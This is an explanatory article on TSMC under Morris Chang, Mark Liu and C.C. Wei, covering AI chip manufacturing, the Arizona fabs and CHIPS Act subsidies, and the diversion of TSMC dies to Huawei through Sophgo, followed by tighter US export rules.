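# TSMC's leadership from Morris Chang to C.C. Wei and the supply of AI chips

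## Morris Chang and the contract chipmaker, 1987–2018

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most of the processors that train and run the leading AI models. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC reported revenue of $122.42 billion, about 40% of a world market it estimated at $305 billion. That market includes packaging, testing and the factories of companies that make their own chips, such as Intel, so the 40% figure understates TSMC's share of the most advanced work. Its 7-nanometre and newer technologies brought in 74% of its wafer revenue. A chip factory takes years to build, so TSMC's leaders decide well in advance how much AI computing power the world can buy.

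### From a design to a working AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. It starts as a design at a fabless company, such as Nvidia or AMD, which sells chips but owns no factory. The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips to its customers' designs. In the foundry's factory, or fab, machines build the circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The foundry then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.

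Each generation of this technology is called a process node and has a label such as N4, N3 or N2. The number once referred to a length on the chip but no longer measures anything. A newer node fits more circuitry into the same area and uses less electricity to do the same work. Designers lay out a chip for one foundry's node, so changing suppliers means redoing much of the design work.

Some dies on every wafer fail, and the share that works is called the yield. Yield tends to be low while a node is new. It is lowest for large dies, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect, and AI processors are among the largest dies made.

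The working dies then go to advanced packaging. For AI accelerators, TSMC mainly uses CoWoS, which it describes as joining several processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. These sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, whose short connections carry data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

Packaging follows wafer production, so whichever step has less capacity limits output. Suppose a wafer carries 60 large dies and 70% of them work. That gives 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators at two dies each. If the packaging line can finish only 15, the dies for the other six wait in stock, and making more wafers doesn't increase output. If the line can finish 30, wafers become the limit, and the foundry must start more of them or improve the yield. At an 80% yield, the same wafer would supply 24 accelerators. The memory comes from other companies and can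 also run short.

### Founding a company on one strength

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments and ran its semiconductor business, then the largest in the world. He left in 1983, worked briefly at General Instrument in New York, and in 1985 moved to Taiwan to head the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed laboratory. A few weeks after he arrived, K.T. Li, the minister behind much of Taiwan's technology policy, asked him to produce a plan for a semiconductor company in about four days.

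In *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, recorded by the industry association SEMI in 2007, Chang recalled that Taiwan had almost no strength in research, circuit design, marketing or patents, but might do well at manufacturing wafers. ITRI had licensed its process from the American company RCA in 1975, when it was already a generation behind, and by 1987 the gap had grown to two and a half generations. In Brookings Institution's *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), a podcast interview, he was more definite about Taiwan's manufacturing ability, saying that the nodes were old but the yield was very good. A pure-play foundry, which makes chips for others and sells none of its own, needed to be good at manufacturing but didn't need the strengths Taiwan lacked.

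Few investors liked the idea. In the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007), Chang told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that TSMC started with $220 million. The state put in 48% and the Dutch electronics company Philips 27%. About a dozen Taiwanese investors supplied the rest. By his count, Chang had persuaded two or three of them, and the government pressed the others to invest. When the largest of these investors wanted to reduce his 5% stake, the premier called him.

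Their doubts were reasonable, because the company had no obvious market. Established chipmakers would send a foundry only products that were losing them money or orders that exceeded their own capacity, and they could withdraw those excess orders at any time. Chang hoped for business from engineers who wanted to start design companies but could not afford a fab. He had met one of them, Gordon Campbell, at General Instrument. Campbell first asked for $50 million, but soon afterwards said he needed only $5 million because he no longer planned to build a fab.

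Chang has given different accounts of whether he foresaw the fabless industry. He told SEMI that he had only hoped for it, but said in Acquired's podcast *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025) that he saw it coming. The first account fits TSMC's early record better. The company lost money in 1987 and 1990, relied largely on leftover work from Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, and grew fast only when fabless companies multiplied from about 1991.

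### Why customers and volume reinforce each other

A chip designer that uses a foundry hands over its plans and depends on one supplier for everything it sells. If the supplier also sells chips, it has a reason to serve itself first when capacity is short. TSMC removed that reason by selling no chips of its own. Chang also set internal incentives that favored customers. He told Huang at the Computer History Museum that he judged fab managers by the number of customer complaints, and that TSMC did not keep a profit-and-loss account for each fab.

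The foundry model also combines many companies' orders in one set of factories. Chang drew on the learning curve, a theory he had applied at Texas Instruments with the Boston Consulting Group, in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time a manufacturer's accumulated output doubles. If the rate were 20%, a company with four times its rival's accumulated output would make the same chip for 64% of the rival's cost. Texas Instruments had cut prices every quarter, even when the market did not require it, to win the volume that would lower its costs. A foundry can reach such volume by combining orders from customers who are each too small to justify a fab, and it can spend the profit on more capacity and the next node. Chang said TSMC put all its profits back into capacity through the 1990s.

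Some competitors tried to spread the expense through joint ventures, in which a customer might own 15% or 20% of a fab and receive that share of its output. Chang thought this was bad for both the chipmaker and the customer. Nvidia's business with TSMC, which began after Huang wrote to him in 1997, grew about fivefold in a year, and a fixed share would have limited that growth. TSMC shared its capacity among customers and moved it from shrinking customers to growing ones.

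That flexibility left TSMC with the investment risk. A customer could ask for wafers and later not want them, so the company sometimes required deposits. After the internet bubble burst, TSMC's sales fell by about a quarter in 2001, and it let customers postpone the orders they had put deposits on.

Around 1999, IBM proposed developing the 130-nanometre node jointly with TSMC. Chang told the Acquired podcast that he refused because TSMC's engineers would have gone to work at IBM and TSMC would have lost the ability to develop a process by itself. TSMC's Taiwanese rival UMC accepted IBM's offer and, according to Chang, came to regret it.

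### WaferTech and the cost of an American fab

TSMC started its first US plant, WaferTech, in 1997. The plant is in Camas, Washington, though Chang calls it the Oregon plant. He told the Brookings Institution that TSMC had expected costs close to Taiwan's, which he now considers "extremely naive". The first years were chaotic. Performance improved after TSMC changed the managers and sent engineers from Taiwan, but 25 years later the same product still cost about 50% more to make there than in Taiwan.

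TSMC kept the plant because it made a profit, but never expanded it. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2010) lists the plant's 2009 capacity as 431,000 eight-inch-equivalent wafers, about 4% of the 9.96 million total. One small plant using older technology is weak evidence of what a large modern fab would cost, and Chang has since raised his estimate. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that he now puts the cost of operating a fab in the US at no less than twice the cost in Taiwan.

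### Rick Tsai's term and the return of 2009

Chang stepped down as chief executive in July 2005 but remained chairman. His successor, Rick Tsai, had risen through the fabs, and Chang had prepared him by having him work in sales and run Vanguard, a smaller foundry affiliated with TSMC. Tsai split operations into an advanced group under Mark Liu and a mainstream group under C.C. Wei. Chang disliked the split because the same customers used both groups, but he believed a chief executive must sometimes make his own mistakes, so he let it stand.

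During the financial crisis, TSMC (2009) reported that consolidated sales for January to June 2009 were 35.3% lower than a year earlier. Tsai dismissed 600 or 700 people because of poor performance reviews, and they protested publicly. Chang had told Tsai to bring any layoff to the board, intending to block it there. He objected partly because severance costs about half a year's pay and training a replacement takes at least another half, so a company that will need the people again within a year gains nothing.

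Customers were unhappy too. Yields on the new 40-nanometre node were poor, and Nvidia, perhaps its largest user, wanted compensation that TSMC refused to discuss. Prices were also falling faster than costs. In June 2009 the board made Chang chief executive again, at 77, and moved Tsai to a new division for solar cells and LEDs. In a statement at the time, carried in Evertiq's *TSMC with Board shuffle* (2009), Chang praised Tsai and spoke of long-term growth. The account of Tsai's failings comes from Chang himself, more than fifteen years later.

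Within weeks Chang offered Nvidia more than $100 million, valid for 48 hours, and Huang accepted. Chang also fixed research spending at 8% of revenue every year, so the research director no longer had to negotiate for it annually. He recalled that the previous level was 6% or 7%, which matches the accounts. TSMC has since let the ratio fall, to 6.5% in 2025, though its revenue was far larger by then.

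The bigger change was in capital expenditure, the money TSMC spends on factories and equipment. It had planned to spend only $1.5 billion in 2009, according to CENS (2009), a Taiwanese trade news service, but raised the budget three times as the market recovered. Actual spending was $2.67 billion, up from $1.89 billion in 2008. Spending jumped in the third quarter of 2009, to $971 million from $166 million in the first quarter and $224 million in the second, and reached $1.31 billion in the fourth. TSMC (2010) forecast about $4.8 billion for 2010, compared with a previous record of $3.3 billion in 2000, according to Digitimes.

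This was only partly a bet against the cycle. Sales in the last quarter of 2009 were already 42.6% higher than a year earlier, and in January 2010 Chang expected nearly every line to run at or above full capacity. The risk was that the increase would prove too large or that demand would not last. He put 94% of the 2010 budget into advanced nodes, where he saw almost no danger of excess capacity for two years because TSMC led the field. He conceded a slight risk of excess on older nodes, but thought the risk of losing market share and customers' confidence by holding back was greater.

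The independent directors were alarmed enough to call TSMC's general counsel before the board met. Chang cited his forecasters and his researchers, who considered the coming 28-nanometre node a "sweet spot", but he admits that he convinced nobody. He asked the directors to let him proceed because he was responsible for running the company. Spending reached $5.9 billion in 2010, and the Taipei Times (2010) reported that TSMC still could not fill all its orders. Smartphone chips then took up much of the 28-nanometre output, though Chang says he did not foresee how large the smartphone market would become.

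In 2009, TSMC made a hire that bears directly on AI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Chiang, Shang-Yi oral history* (2022), the company asked Shang-Yi Chiang, its retired head of research, to come back, and he chose two projects: leadership in transistors, and advanced packaging, which includes CoWoS.

### Winning Apple

Apple approached Chang in late 2010, after he had committed to 28 nanometres. Jeff Williams, a senior Apple operations executive, wanted iPhone processors at 20 nanometres, a half step that TSMC had not planned. TSMC lacked the engineers to develop two nodes at once, so accepting meant delaying the 16-nanometre node. Williams also proposed a gross margin of 40% for TSMC, which was then earning about 45%.

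Chang told Acquired that he agreed to supply half the volume Apple asked for and borrowed billions of dollars to do it. Williams suggested cancelling the dividend instead. Chang declined because about a third of the shareholders cared seriously about the dividend and he expected the share price to collapse without it.

In February 2011 Apple paused the talks for two months to consider Intel. Chang thought TSMC was about equal to Intel in technology and better at manufacturing, and he knew Intel's customers in Taiwan, none of whom liked or trusted it. When he visited a month later, Tim Cook told him not to worry because Intel did not know how to be a foundry. Chang took Cook to mean service, the habit of answering every customer request courteously, even the irrational ones.

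Samsung, which had not taken the 20-nanometre detour, had the next node ready first, and Apple gave its initial orders to Samsung, its main rival in phones. This shocked Chang, who had counted on converting 80% or 90% of the new equipment to that node. TSMC had its version ready about half a year later and got most of the business, as Williams had promised. Apple would evidently buy from a competitor that had a better node, so a foundry's independence was worth little unless its technology kept up.

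### Choosing the next leaders

After the failed handover to Tsai, Chang looked for a successor who understood customers as well as factories. In 2009 he merged the two operating groups and created a single business development department to find future markets. He first asked Liu to run it, but Liu asked why he should give up 10,000 subordinates for a unit of 60 or 70. Wei accepted the job, and later had to tell Apple's buyers that TSMC would fill only half their order.

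According to Chang's memoir, as reported in Semafor's *TSMC founder Morris Chang reveals chip industry intel in new memoir* (2024), he twice asked Huang to consider running TSMC, but Huang declined. From 2013 Liu and Wei served as co-chief executives while Chang remained chairman. Chang retired in June 2018, aged 86, leaving Liu as chairman and Wei as sole chief executive.

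## Mark Liu and C.C. Wei share the leadership and commit to Arizona, 2018–2024

Chang had announced the split of roles between Liu and Wei eight months before he retired, and called it "dual leadership" (TSMC, 2017). He would leave the board and take no part in management. All the sitting directors agreed to stand again and to support the two men.

According to *Morris Chang of TSMC to Retire in June, 2018* (Lu, 2017), Liu was to lead the board and make the company's important decisions. Wei would plan and carry out the strategy for raising revenue and answer directly to the board. The trade site Design & Reuse reported that the new board made Wei vice chairman as well as chief executive when it met on June 5, 2018.

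The two men mostly kept to this division in public. Liu explained the Arizona delays to investors and gave television interviews about Taiwan. When TSMC announced its American subsidy in April 2024, Liu discussed the CHIPS Act and the US operations in his statement, while Wei discussed the AI companies and other customers who wanted the chips.

### One Arizona fab becomes three

In May 2020 TSMC announced that it would build an advanced fab in Arizona, its second US manufacturing site after WaferTech. It planned a 5-nanometre fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month and more than 1,600 employees (TSMC, 2020). Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024. TSMC planned to spend about $12 billion in total on the project from 2021 to 2029.

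Chang later told the Brookings Institution that TSMC committed to Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government" and that the decision was Liu's. US export rules also ended TSMC's business with Huawei in the year it made the commitment.

When TSMC committed to Arizona in 2020, the United States had no chip subsidy law. The company wrote that new American investment policies would be "crucial to the success of this project". Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022. It set aside $39 billion in grants and $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, as Transport Topics reported, and created a 25% tax credit.

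By 2023 the project had grown to two fabs and $40 billion. *TSMC wins $6.6 billion US subsidy for Arizona chip production* (Shepardson and Kelly, 2024) reported that TSMC added a third fab and another $25 billion in April 2024. That brought the total to more than $65 billion. Average planned spending per fab had risen from $12 billion to about $22 billion. Some of the increase reflects newer technology, which needs more expensive equipment. The first fab would now make 4-nanometre chips, and the other two would go down to 2 nanometres or beyond. TSMC also said that each fab would have about twice the cleanroom area of a standard one.

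### The delays and the dispute over workers

In July 2023 Liu told investors that the first fab would not start production until 2025, instead of late 2024 as TSMC had hoped. He attributed the delay to "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" (Gordon, 2023). He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers for a short period (KTAR, *TSMC delays start of Phoenix chip factory production, citing skilled worker shortage*, 2023).

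Aaron Butler, who headed the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, replied angrily in a newspaper column that its members had built and equipped Intel's fabs in the state for 40 years. The council represented more than 15,000 workers and, by his account, had supplied every hour of labor TSMC requested. Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers* also reported that he accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in foreign workers at lower pay.

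Liu and Butler were partly talking about different things. Hawkins (2024) reports in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* that TSMC had trouble finding people to install advanced equipment, and a count of hours supplied can't show whether the workers had that skill. The Intel record is better evidence for the unions, because those crews had equipped fabs as well as built them. Hawkins also mentions difficulties with safety and management at the site.

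TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023. Construction Dive set out its terms:

- The council would recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors, and TSMC would help develop the training.
- TSMC would share its safety assessments, audits and incident records.
- TSMC would concentrate on hiring locally, but it and its suppliers could employ foreign workers with specialized experience.
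- The two sides would meet every quarter, and one of those meetings each year would forecast how many workers the project needed.

Under the third term, TSMC kept the right to bring in specialists, which it had said it needed, and the unions got a stated preference for local workers.

The agreement did not prevent a second delay. In January 2024 Liu moved the start of production at the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. He again cited the shortage of skilled workers, and added that TSMC was having trouble securing US government funding. The company still had no award nearly four years after announcing the project and well over a year after the CHIPS Act became law. The delay was therefore also useful to TSMC in the negotiations, although Liu never publicly presented it that way.

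### The CHIPS Act award

The Commerce Department and TSMC signed nonbinding preliminary terms on April 8, 2024. The department made the final award on November 15, after finishing its checks, and kept the main amounts unchanged.

| Item | Amount | How TSMC receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Up to $6.6 billion | In stages, as the Arizona subsidiary completes construction, production and commercial milestones |
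| Loans | Up to $5 billion | Against money the subsidiary has invested in capital expenditure |
| Investment tax credit | Up to 25% of qualified capital expenditure | Through a separate application to the US Treasury |

The grants come to about 10% of the planned $65 billion. If all $65 billion qualified for the tax credit at the full rate, the credit would be about $16 billion, two and a half times the grants. That is an upper limit, because the credit applies only to qualified capital expenditure. TSMC has to repay the loans, so their value to the company is whatever interest they save it.

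The government pays the grant as TSMC reaches milestones, so it won't pay the full amount for a fab that TSMC leaves unfinished. The final contract also protected TSMC. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and he and congressional Republicans had indicated that they might repeal the CHIPS Act. According to Axios' *Biden administration finalizes $6.6 billion TSMC award* (2024), the award would survive repeal because it was a binding contract. TSMC was only the second company to finalize an award under the act.

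In April, TSMC (2024) announced that its second fab would make 2-nanometre as well as 3-nanometre chips, starting in 2028. The final award in November, as summarized by NIST, the Commerce Department agency that ran the program, listed only 3-nanometre technology for that fab. It put 2-nanometre chips and the more advanced A16 node in the third fab, which was due to start production by the end of the decade. Production of 2-nanometre chips might therefore begin up to two years later than the April announcement implied. The award also included $65 million for training workers.

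The first fab beat its revised schedule. It made its first engineering wafers, which are for testing and not for sale, in April 2024. In October Wei expected volume production at the beginning of 2025, but the fab reached it in the last quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). Production therefore began in the year TSMC had named in 2020, though on the N4 node instead of the original 5-nanometre process.

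### Chang's objection and the first results

Chang thought the American effort was a mistake, and he said so while TSMC was building in Arizona. He first criticized it directly in 2021, at a forum in Taipei, after the Senate had passed $52 billion in chip subsidies but before the bill became law. He said that even after spending hundreds of billions of dollars, the US would have an incomplete supply chain and much higher costs than before. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC founder chides US plan for full chip supply chain onshore* also reported that he suggested some supporters were acting out of self-interest. He named Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, who argued that Taiwan was unsafe while Intel hoped for a share of the subsidies.

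In 2022 Morris Chang told the Brookings Institution that the effort to increase US chip production was "a very expensive exercise in futility". American manufacturing was strong in the 1950s and 1960s, he said, but from the 1970s its best people moved to better-paid work in chip design, the internet industry and finance. He thought this was good for the country and bad only for chip factories. As evidence of high US costs, he cited the lasting 50% cost gap between WaferTech and Taiwan. He expected subsidies to raise US output somewhat, but at unit costs too high to compete in world markets.

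The early yields count against this argument's claim about talent. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's US division, told a webinar that the Arizona fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Hawkins learned this from a participant, and TSMC declined to comment directly on the event. A month later NIST described the yields as on par with those of similar factories in Taiwan. Either result is better than Chang's account would suggest. But both come from before volume production, and TSMC had sent technicians from Taiwan to help, so they don't show that an American workforce could have achieved these yields alone.

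A good yield also doesn't guarantee a low cost, and TSMC has not given a cost per wafer for Arizona to compare with Chang's 50%. The closest figure comes from its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, who warned in July 2026 that the overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. That figure covers fabs in several countries, so it can't be converted into a cost ratio for one of them. It does support Chang's view that making chips costs more in the United States, and TSMC evidently doesn't expect the gap to close soon.

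Arizona's profits at first seem to be the strongest evidence against him. The subsidiary lost NT$14.3 billion in 2024 and earned NT$16.1 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, profit fell 99% from the previous quarter to NT$41 million, Taiwan News reported, during a period when a shortage of industrial gas briefly interrupted production. In the first half of 2026, Arizona earned NT$36.1 billion (about $1.1 billion), more than any other overseas TSMC site but only about 2.4% of the company's net profit, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* (2026).

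The Arizona results contradict Chang's forecast that US-made chips would be uncompetitive, since Nvidia, Apple, Google and Microsoft have reportedly booked all of the plant's output. The plant's profit alone does not contradict him, because he never said that an American fab must lose money, and WaferTech also made a profit despite its higher costs. AI companies have been short of chips and willing to pay for them, so even a high-cost fab can sell everything it makes. A fall in demand would be a harder test, and depreciation will be another, because each new fab adds equipment costs to the accounts before it earns much. Arizona's profit had already slipped 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

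Chang was right about the supply chain under the 2024 plan, which included three fabs but no advanced packaging plant. Dies made in Arizona would still have to be packaged elsewhere to become AI accelerators. TSMC has since expanded its planned US investment, first to $165 billion, and the plans now include two packaging facilities.

Whether the money was wasted depends on the project's purpose. It looks like a poor way to make cheap chips, but its American supporters mostly wanted insurance against losing the supply from Taiwan. Chang set that purpose aside by assuming that there would be no war. If there were one, he said, the United States would have "more than chips to worry about". That may be true, but having other worries would not be a reason for the country to do without the chips.

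### Liu on the risk to Taiwan

Liu had to talk about war more directly. According to Asia Times, his first television interview was with *60 Minutes* in 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage that had stopped car factories. CBS News' *Chip shortage highlights U.S. dependence on fragile supply chain* reports that carmakers cancelled their orders when sales collapsed in March 2020, so TSMC stopped making their chips, and demand then returned sooner than expected. The shortage showed Americans how much they relied on factories in Asia, although it had nothing to do with China.

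The interviewer asked Liu about the "Silicon Shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. In remarks quoted by Fierce Electronics, Liu said the whole world will "not let the war happen in this region" because it needs Taiwan's technology industry and war would go against every country's interest. He added, more guardedly, that he hoped war would not come.

He made a different argument a year later, on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022). The interview aired on July 31, two days before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan over China's objections. Liu said that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories "non-operable" and that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Van Gerven quoted his reasons at more length in *TSMC chairman*. A fab depends on a real-time connection with the outside world for chemicals, materials and spare parts, and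 for software that diagnoses faults in its machines. If an army took the buildings, the foreign suppliers could stop deliveries and cut off the diagnostics, and production would fail.

The mechanism is plausible, and it gives an invader who wants TSMC's output a reason to stay away. It does much less to deter a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons, or one that would be content to see its rivals lose their chips. For TSMC's customers, the result is the same whether an invader runs the fabs or nobody does, so Liu's argument also supports having some capacity in Arizona. The *60 Minutes* argument counts against building there. If other countries protect Taiwan because they depend on it, every advanced fab built abroad weakens that protection a little. The original Arizona plan, at 20,000 wafers a month, was too small to change much, but the tension between the two arguments grew with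 each expansion.

In the same CNN interview, Liu said that a war would have no winners and pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a lesson. The Taipei Times reported his view that chips would probably not be the most important worry in a war, because an invasion would destroy the rules-based world order. He also said that people in Taiwan had earned their democracy and wanted to choose their own way of life.

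Liu was still chairman when TSMC announced the preliminary award in April 2024. By the time the Commerce Department completed it in November, he had left and Wei was both chairman and chief executive.

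## TSMC-made chips reach Huawei through Sophgo, and US rules tighten, 2020–2026

In the autumn of 2024, while the Commerce Department was still completing TSMC's CHIPS Act award, a TSMC die was found inside a Huawei AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, for four years. The department has since investigated TSMC's role and twice tightened the rules for foundries.

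### Why US law reaches a fab in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC's fabs use American equipment, so TSMC can need a US license for a chip that it makes in Taiwan from a Chinese company's design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

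Some controls depend on the customer. Huawei is on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods or technology without a license. In 2020 the US government extended that restriction to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American equipment. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 AI processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

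Other controls depend on the chip. They date to October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and stop TSMC from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a license. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, extended the license requirement to companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also gave foundries "red flags" to help them recognise restricted designs, as the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted at the time.

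A Chinese designer that was not on the Entity List could still have TSMC make less powerful chips. Huawei could therefore obtain TSMC dies if another company placed the orders and TSMC failed to recognise what it was making.

### The Sophgo orders

Sophgo is a Chinese company that designs AI chips for particular tasks, such as video analysis. Heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reported that one of its founders was apparently Micree Zhan, the head of Bitmain, which makes machines for mining cryptocurrency. Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced nodes and would have had a lot to lose if TSMC had cut it off, so Heise thought that any involvement with Huawei would be surprising.

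In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. Earlier reports had attributed the chip to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The die matched a chip that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended its shipments to Sophgo.

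Sophgo denied in October 2024 having any business relationship with Huawei. That could be literally true if an intermediary was involved, but it doesn't explain how a chip matching Sophgo's order got into Huawei's processor. Neither does TSMC's statement that it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, because TSMC can only vouch for its direct sales.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

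### How many dies Huawei obtained

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who follows Chinese AI development, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's order and that they probably went to Huawei. Reuters reported his estimate in April 2025 without including his method, in an article that Claims Journal carried as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*.

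Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's stockpile at over 2.9 million, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The officials' figure is a lower bound, so it is compatible with the higher estimates.

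The number of processors is smaller than the number of dies because Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two of them. Two million dies would make at most one million 910Cs. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a CSIS estimate of about 750,000, which implies that Huawei would lose about a quarter of the dies while making the processors. With the same losses, 2.9 million dies would make almost 1.1 million processors.

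The TSMC stockpile could have covered most or all of the dies Huawei needed for its Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated shipments of 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, about 1.3 million in total. These needed between 1.3 million and 2.6 million dies before any losses, depending on how many had two dies. A later teardown described by Notebookcheck found TSMC dies in the 910C as well, at a time when SMIC was still struggling with its 7-nanometre yields.

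The dies therefore gave Huawei time while SMIC improved. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could eventually make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. By then memory had become scarcer than dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A few million more dies would now help Huawei little unless it also got enough memory to use them.

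### What TSMC could have known

TSMC wrote in its April 2025 annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses products containing its chips, and for what. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC said this limited its ability to prevent unintended uses. The constraint is real, because a die may pass from the designer to a packaging company, a server maker and a distributor, and the foundry has no contract with most of them.

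Heim told Reuters that the chip was plainly designed for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. Before making any wafers, a foundry can also use the customer's layout to measure the die, estimate the number of transistors and see what kind of memory the chip connects to.

Whether the chip was powerful enough to need a license for any Chinese customer is probably the most important question in the case. If it was, TSMC could have stopped the orders without knowing anything about Huawei. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. The limits changed in November 2023, and none of the estimates separates the dies TSMC shipped before then from those it shipped afterwards.

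On balance, TSMC's critics have the better argument. Under the 2023 rule, foundries were already supposed to look for warning signs in a chip's design, which TSMC could do without following a die through the supply chain. TSMC does have a reasonable defence in that Sophgo designed AI chips, so an AI design from Sophgo was not suspicious in itself. But the chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had once manufactured. Comparing the two layouts might have exposed the orders, although TSMC may have been reluctant to make such comparisons routinely because customers trust a foundry to keep their designs apart.

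### The possible penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules, so a $1 billion fine implies at least $500 million of such transactions. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, according to an article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. That comes to about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies.

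The government has settled for much less than the maximum in other Huawei cases. The American disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*, reported a $36 million penalty for the German engineering company Bosch, which sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024.

| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
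|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| TSMC, if fined the maximum | At least $500 million (implied) | $1 billion or more (reported as possible) | 200% |

At Seagate's rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million on $500 million of sales, and at Bosch's rate $250 million. TSMC could argue for leniency because it sold to Sophgo, not directly to Huawei as those two companies did, and because it reported the match to Washington. But AI processors matter more to US policy than disk drives do, and the officials now in charge have promised to be stricter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke in March 2025 of "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told senators at his nomination hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern".

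Even $1 billion would be less than 1% of TSMC's revenue for 2025. Losing the US government's goodwill is a bigger risk for the company while Taiwan negotiates over tariffs and TSMC builds factories in Arizona.

By early December 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC had announced a charge, a settlement, a fine or any other outcome in the Sophgo case. The department normally begins such a case by sending a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. In November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that export penalties had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. Their statement concerned a different investigation and did not mention TSMC, but we can infer little from the omission because the two departments said they don't usually comment on open investigations.

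### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS also changed what a foundry must do before it ships chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on January 16, 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the rule to the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei.

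The rule starts from a presumption. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, which broadly means one made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, the law treats it as a restricted data center chip unless the exporter can show otherwise. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out the presumption. Under the original rule, as BIS explained when it announced the measure, an exporter could overcome it in three ways:

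- An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors in the finished chip.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and verifies the number of transistors.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A foundry can estimate a transistor count from the layout it manufactures, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's performance claims.

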